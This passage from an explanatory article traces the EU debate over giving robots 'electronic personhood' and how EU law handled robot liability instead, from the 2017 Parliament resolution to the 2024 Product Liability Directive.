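The letter's signatories argued that if the status were modelled on that of a human being, a robot would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. They said this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Nevejans had made a similar argument in 2016, asking whether an agricultural robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary before it looked after an elderly person. These were fair questions about Delvaux's draft, but by the time of the letter Parliament had removed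 the draft's references to a robot's rights and to payments for its services.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also opposed electronic persons, but their account of legal personality undermines this part of the letter. They described personality as a collection of rights and duties from which lawmakers can choose. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was an international person and could bring claims against states, but did not have all the rights and duties of a state. The legal scholars Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert, who defended legal personality for AI in 2020, likewise treated it as a legal fiction that can serve practical ends.

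Some legal theorists reject the idea that personality can be divided up, and regard it as a single status that an entity either has or lacks. In the United States, Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to AI, animals or elements of the environment, and Utah followed with a similar law in 2024.

Even if lawmakers can choose, they could not give a robot duties without any rights. To pay compensation, it would have to own money, and somebody would need to be able to contest claims on its behalf. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so an electronic person might be able to invoke the Convention to protect its money, as companies can. That is far from a right to dignity or citizenship, but it means that Parliament did not fully settle the question of rights by deleting the word.

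The signatories rejected the company model because a company has humans to represent and direct it, and in their view a robot does not. Nevejans had argued that if a human acts for the electronic person, lawmakers have built a sophisticated mechanism that achieves nothing useful, and that if no human does, the law treats a machine without consciousness or will as an independent legal actor.

Lawmakers could avoid the second problem by appointing a representative for the robot. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this power to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging an important watershed. But a representative does not solve the first problem. If a human must act for the robot anyway, defenders of the status still have to explain why that person or the robot's owner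 should not owe the compensation.

A trust is closer to the compensation scheme in the resolution, since a trustee holds assets for the benefit of others. The signatories objected that trusts are extremely complex, would not settle who was liable and would still need a human trustee. The last objection is weak if the goal is to compensate victims, because human managers can run a compensation fund. But for the same reason, lawmakers could set up the fund without making the robot a person.

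At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries also questioned whether the EU had the power to create the status. Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, might one day provide a legal basis. But the RENFORCE Blog's report of the seminar concluded that an entirely new EU civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve.

Some critics objected to the word "person" itself. Nevejans feared it would blur the line between humans and machines and call Europe's humanist foundations into question. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, welcomed the debate on liability but warned of risks in giving robots legal personality.

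Pizzetti tried to meet this concern with "legal agentivity", a category between persons and things. The most advanced robots would remain products, but the law would recognise their ability to act in legal transactions. He would keep them separate from humans because machines cannot share in equal human dignity. He found precedents for limited legal status in medical law, which protects some interests before birth and after death. He also noted that Roman law generally treated slaves as things but let them perform some legally effective acts, such as spending a limited sum called the *peculium*.

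The *peculium* also limited the master's risk when a slave traded, because the master's liability for the slave's contracts generally stopped at the value of that sum. Calling a robot an agent instead of a person would avoid some of the symbolism that Nevejans objected to, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether the maker or owner must pay when the robot's money runs out.

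## How the Commission responded and what EU law did instead

The European Commission never proposed electronic persons. From February 2017 it held that existing EU law covered much of what robots might do, and that lawmakers should adjust that law where it failed.

### The replies of 2017 and 2018

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, science and innovation, set out this position in the European Parliament debate of 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive, and said the Commission was looking at whether they needed adjusting. He agreed with Parliament that the complexity of digital technology made it hard to determine who was liable for a failure, but he wanted more evidence before legislating. The Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems,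 evaluating the 1985 Product Liability Directive and planning cross-border routes for testing automated cars. The published summary of his speech does not mention electronic persons.

The Commission's formal reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, followed on 16 May 2017. According to a summary by the law firm Covington in the National Law Review, the Commission would assess how far the Product Liability Directive could apply to advanced robots. It would also study liability for whoever creates a risk and liability for whoever is best able to manage it, which was the option Delvaux preferred. It rejected Parliament's idea of an EU agency for robotics in favour of an advisory body, and had yet to decide whether the law needed definitions of different kinds of smart robot. The summary mentions insurance only for autonomous cars and does not mention a compensation fund or electronic persons.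 A short summary could easily omit either topic, so this is weak evidence that the Commission ignored them.

On 25 April 2018, less than two weeks after Delvaux had answered the open letter against electronic persons, the European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* acknowledged that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they first went into operation, and that some safety and liability rules might need review. An expert group would help the Commission decide which ones did.

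An accompanying Commission staff paper, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), called the existing rules "a stable framework that incites investment, innovation and risk-taking". It cited the 2017 resolution in one sentence of its introduction, as a call for updated liability rules for cars and robots. It also noted that updates, patches and extensions can change a product's software after the product goes on sale, a problem that would shape the later law. A year later, an article from Maastricht University described the AI strategy as a "blocking wall", at least for the time being, to further discussion of electronic persons at EU level.

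### The expert group of 2019

In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies concluded in its report that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group argued that even when a machine was fully autonomous, the harm it caused generally came from a risk that some existing person had created or controlled. If the law did not hold that person liable, lawmakers should change it to do so instead of creating a new legal person to hold liable.

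The group's other main reason was that an electronic person would need assets to compensate victims, as the law firm Hannes Snellman noted in its summary. The experts asked who would provide them. Suppose a self-driving car is itself liable for an accident. If the car has too little money, the victim will try to recover the rest from whoever benefits from the car, and courts will have to decide when to allow this, as they do with companies. If the car has as much money as existing liability and insurance rules would provide, the victim is no better off and the car's legal personality is a formality.

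This argument against electronic persons is strong where somebody is already liable, but weaker where nobody is, because even a poorly funded robot would then pay the victim something. For those cases, the experts proposed extending human liability. They recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could typically cause significant harm in public places. They also recommended that someone who uses a machine to do a human assistant's work be liable for it as an employer is for an employee.

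They also recommended that new technologies record data on their operation where appropriate, according to *Liability for AI*, a summary from the Society for Computers and Law. If the records were missing or the defendant withheld them, the burden of proof would shift from the victim to the defendant.

The group was more cautious than Parliament about insurance and funds. It thought compulsory insurance could be suitable where harm was likely to be frequent or severe and the operator might be unable to pay. It saw compensation funds as a way to protect people who had a valid claim but could not collect, for example because the liable person was uninsured or unknown. Delvaux, by contrast, had wanted a fund for victims of accidents for which nobody was liable.

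Bertolini, whose 2014 chapter had suggested giving some care robots their own capital, was among the critics. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, he and a co-author objected to the "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood as a way to address liability, and to the group's consideration of compulsory insurance and no-fault funds without enough context. The second objection matters more to victims, because insurance and funds do not depend on the robot's legal status.

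The experts were due to present their report to JURI on 9 January 2020. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* said the Commission might "turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's calls for robot personality. By October 2020, the new Parliament had dropped those calls too.

### Parliament changes course

On 20 October 2020 Parliament asked for a regulation on AI liability and attached a complete draft. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's register of procedures. Paragraph 7 of Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Recital 6 of the draft went further, stating that any change to the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

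Parliament still thought it could be very difficult, or even impossible, to trace harm to a particular human decision. In 2017 it had listed electronic persons as one possible answer. It now wanted to make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, without requiring the victim to identify the decision that caused the harm. Nevejans had recommended much the same in 2016.

The draft regulation covered operators. A "frontend operator", such as a firm running delivery robots, benefits from using the system and has some control over its risk. A "backend operator" continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. If both were involved in an accident, the victim could claim the full amount from either, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

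Under Article 4, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. They could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but they would not be liable for damage caused by extraordinary events beyond their control (force majeure). Frontend and backend operators would both need enough insurance to cover the compensation they might owe. Parliament wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months.

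For all other systems, Article 8 kept fault liability but presumed that the operator was at fault. An operator could rebut this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. If a hacker caused the damage, the operator would pay when the victim could not trace the hacker or the hacker had no money.

Article 5 limited what an operator of a high-risk system would owe:

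- up to €2 million for death or for harm to health or physical integrity
- up to €1 million for damage to property, or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss

These ceilings applied to each accident, not to each victim. If a robot injured ten people and each lost €400,000, the €4 million total would exceed the ceiling and each would receive €200,000. The cellist's losses, €600,000 for her injuries and €150,000 for her cello, are both within the limits. If delivery robots were on the high-risk list, the robot's operator would owe her the full €750,000 even without being at fault.

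Parliament had therefore given up the electronic person but kept a form of limited liability. The draft preserved claims under contract and product liability law but did not list ordinary negligence claims, so it was unclear whether the ten victims could recover the rest of their losses by proving that the operator had been careless. Critics of electronic persons had feared that victims would go short because the debtor had limited funds, but under this draft they could have gone just as short even if the operator had ample funds.

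Parliament also changed its position on the fund, and now opposed using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance. It suggested instead that member states set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as a mass accident in which losses far exceeded the ceilings, or an accident involving a dangerous system that had no compulsory insurance because it was not yet on the high-risk list.

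### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation Parliament had drafted. One would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, would make it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

The AI Liability Directive would have left national fault rules in place and changed only how a victim could prove a case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the victim showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output or its failure to produce one, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output or failure. The victim would still have had to show that the output or failure caused the damage. The Commission put off strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance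 to a review several years later.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw even this modest directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to limited consensus among member states and to resistance from companies worried about innovation and lawsuits. As a result, the EU has no general law on when a robot's operator must pay for damage the robot causes, although operators were the focus of both the expert group's report and the 2020 resolution.

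### The Product Liability Directive of 2024

The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853, which Parliament and the Council adopted in October 2024. It keeps the 1985 directive's basic scheme, in which the victim must prove a defect but not fault. Its main changes address the weaknesses that Parliament and Bertolini saw in the old rules.

Lawyers had long disagreed over whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive it does, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The law thus covers far more than the physical robots Parliament had in mind in 2017. It does not apply to free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its robot is liable if the software makes the robot defective.

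A court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that were still under their control.

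In the warehouse example, the robot's maker could no longer defeat the visitor's claim just by pointing out that the robot had learned its route after delivery. If the maker still controlled the software, the question would be whether a robot that could learn such a route was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

The directive also eases the burden of proof. Once the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

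Victims also have more defendants to choose from. They can sue the maker of the finished robot or the maker of a defective component, and either may have to pay the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer. Because victims can seek the full amount from one firm, an electronic person would lose much of its advantage as a single defendant when several firms supplied a robot's parts.

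Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after that date, so the 1985 rules will still govern many accidents with older robots for years. If a country misses the deadline, a victim cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

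### What remains of the liability gap

The new directive helps many victims of defective robots who would otherwise have struggled to prove the defect. It does little for someone injured by a robot that was as safe as people could expect. If the cellist could not show that a robot that took a shortcut across a crowded forecourt was defective, she would have to sue the operator under national law, and the outcome could depend on where the accident happened. French law generally makes whoever controls a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault. German law generally requires fault, with exceptions such as strict liability for the keepers of cars.

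The defence for undiscoverable defects, which worried Bertolini in 2014, also survives, though it now depends on what could be known while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states can restrict this defence, but where it applies, it does not fit easily with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A court might have to decide whether a company that knew its robot could behave unpredictably should have discovered the particular behaviour that injured someone.

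The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Unlike the amateur cellist, a professional who used her cello only for work could not claim for it. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad contract made by a machine, although Parliament had raised the problem of machines making contracts in its 2017 resolution.

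### What became of each option

None of the six options in paragraph 59 became a general EU rule for robots. The closest equivalents are narrower, and most come from laws written for other purposes.

| Option in paragraph 59 | Parliament's position in 2020 | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compulsory insurance | Required for operators of high-risk AI | None for robots in general. Compulsory motor insurance covers self-driving cars but not vehicles that cannot exceed 14 km/h, such as typical pavement delivery robots |
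| (b) Compensation fund | No publicly funded EU scheme; temporary national funds for exceptional cases | No EU fund. The 2024 directive lets member states use or create schemes for victims of defective products who cannot obtain compensation |
| (c) Limited liability for those who pay into a fund or insurance | Ceilings of €2 million and €1 million, whether or not the operator paid into a fund | None. The 2024 directive also removed member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items |
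| (d) One fund or one for each category of robot | Not taken up | No EU fund to organise |
| (e) Public register linking each robot to its fund | A list of high-risk types of AI, not of individual robots | The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk AI systems, with no link to compensation funds |
| (f) Electronic persons | Rejected as unnecessary | None |

Compulsory insurance and the fund had far more support than electronic persons, including from the Bar Council and Nevejans, but the EU introduced neither for robots in general. In the invented accident, they would have covered €700,000 of the cellist's €750,000 in losses without proof of fault or a defect. If the robot was not defective and its operator was careful, EU law still gives her nobody to claim from, and she may receive nothing in a country that requires proof of fault.
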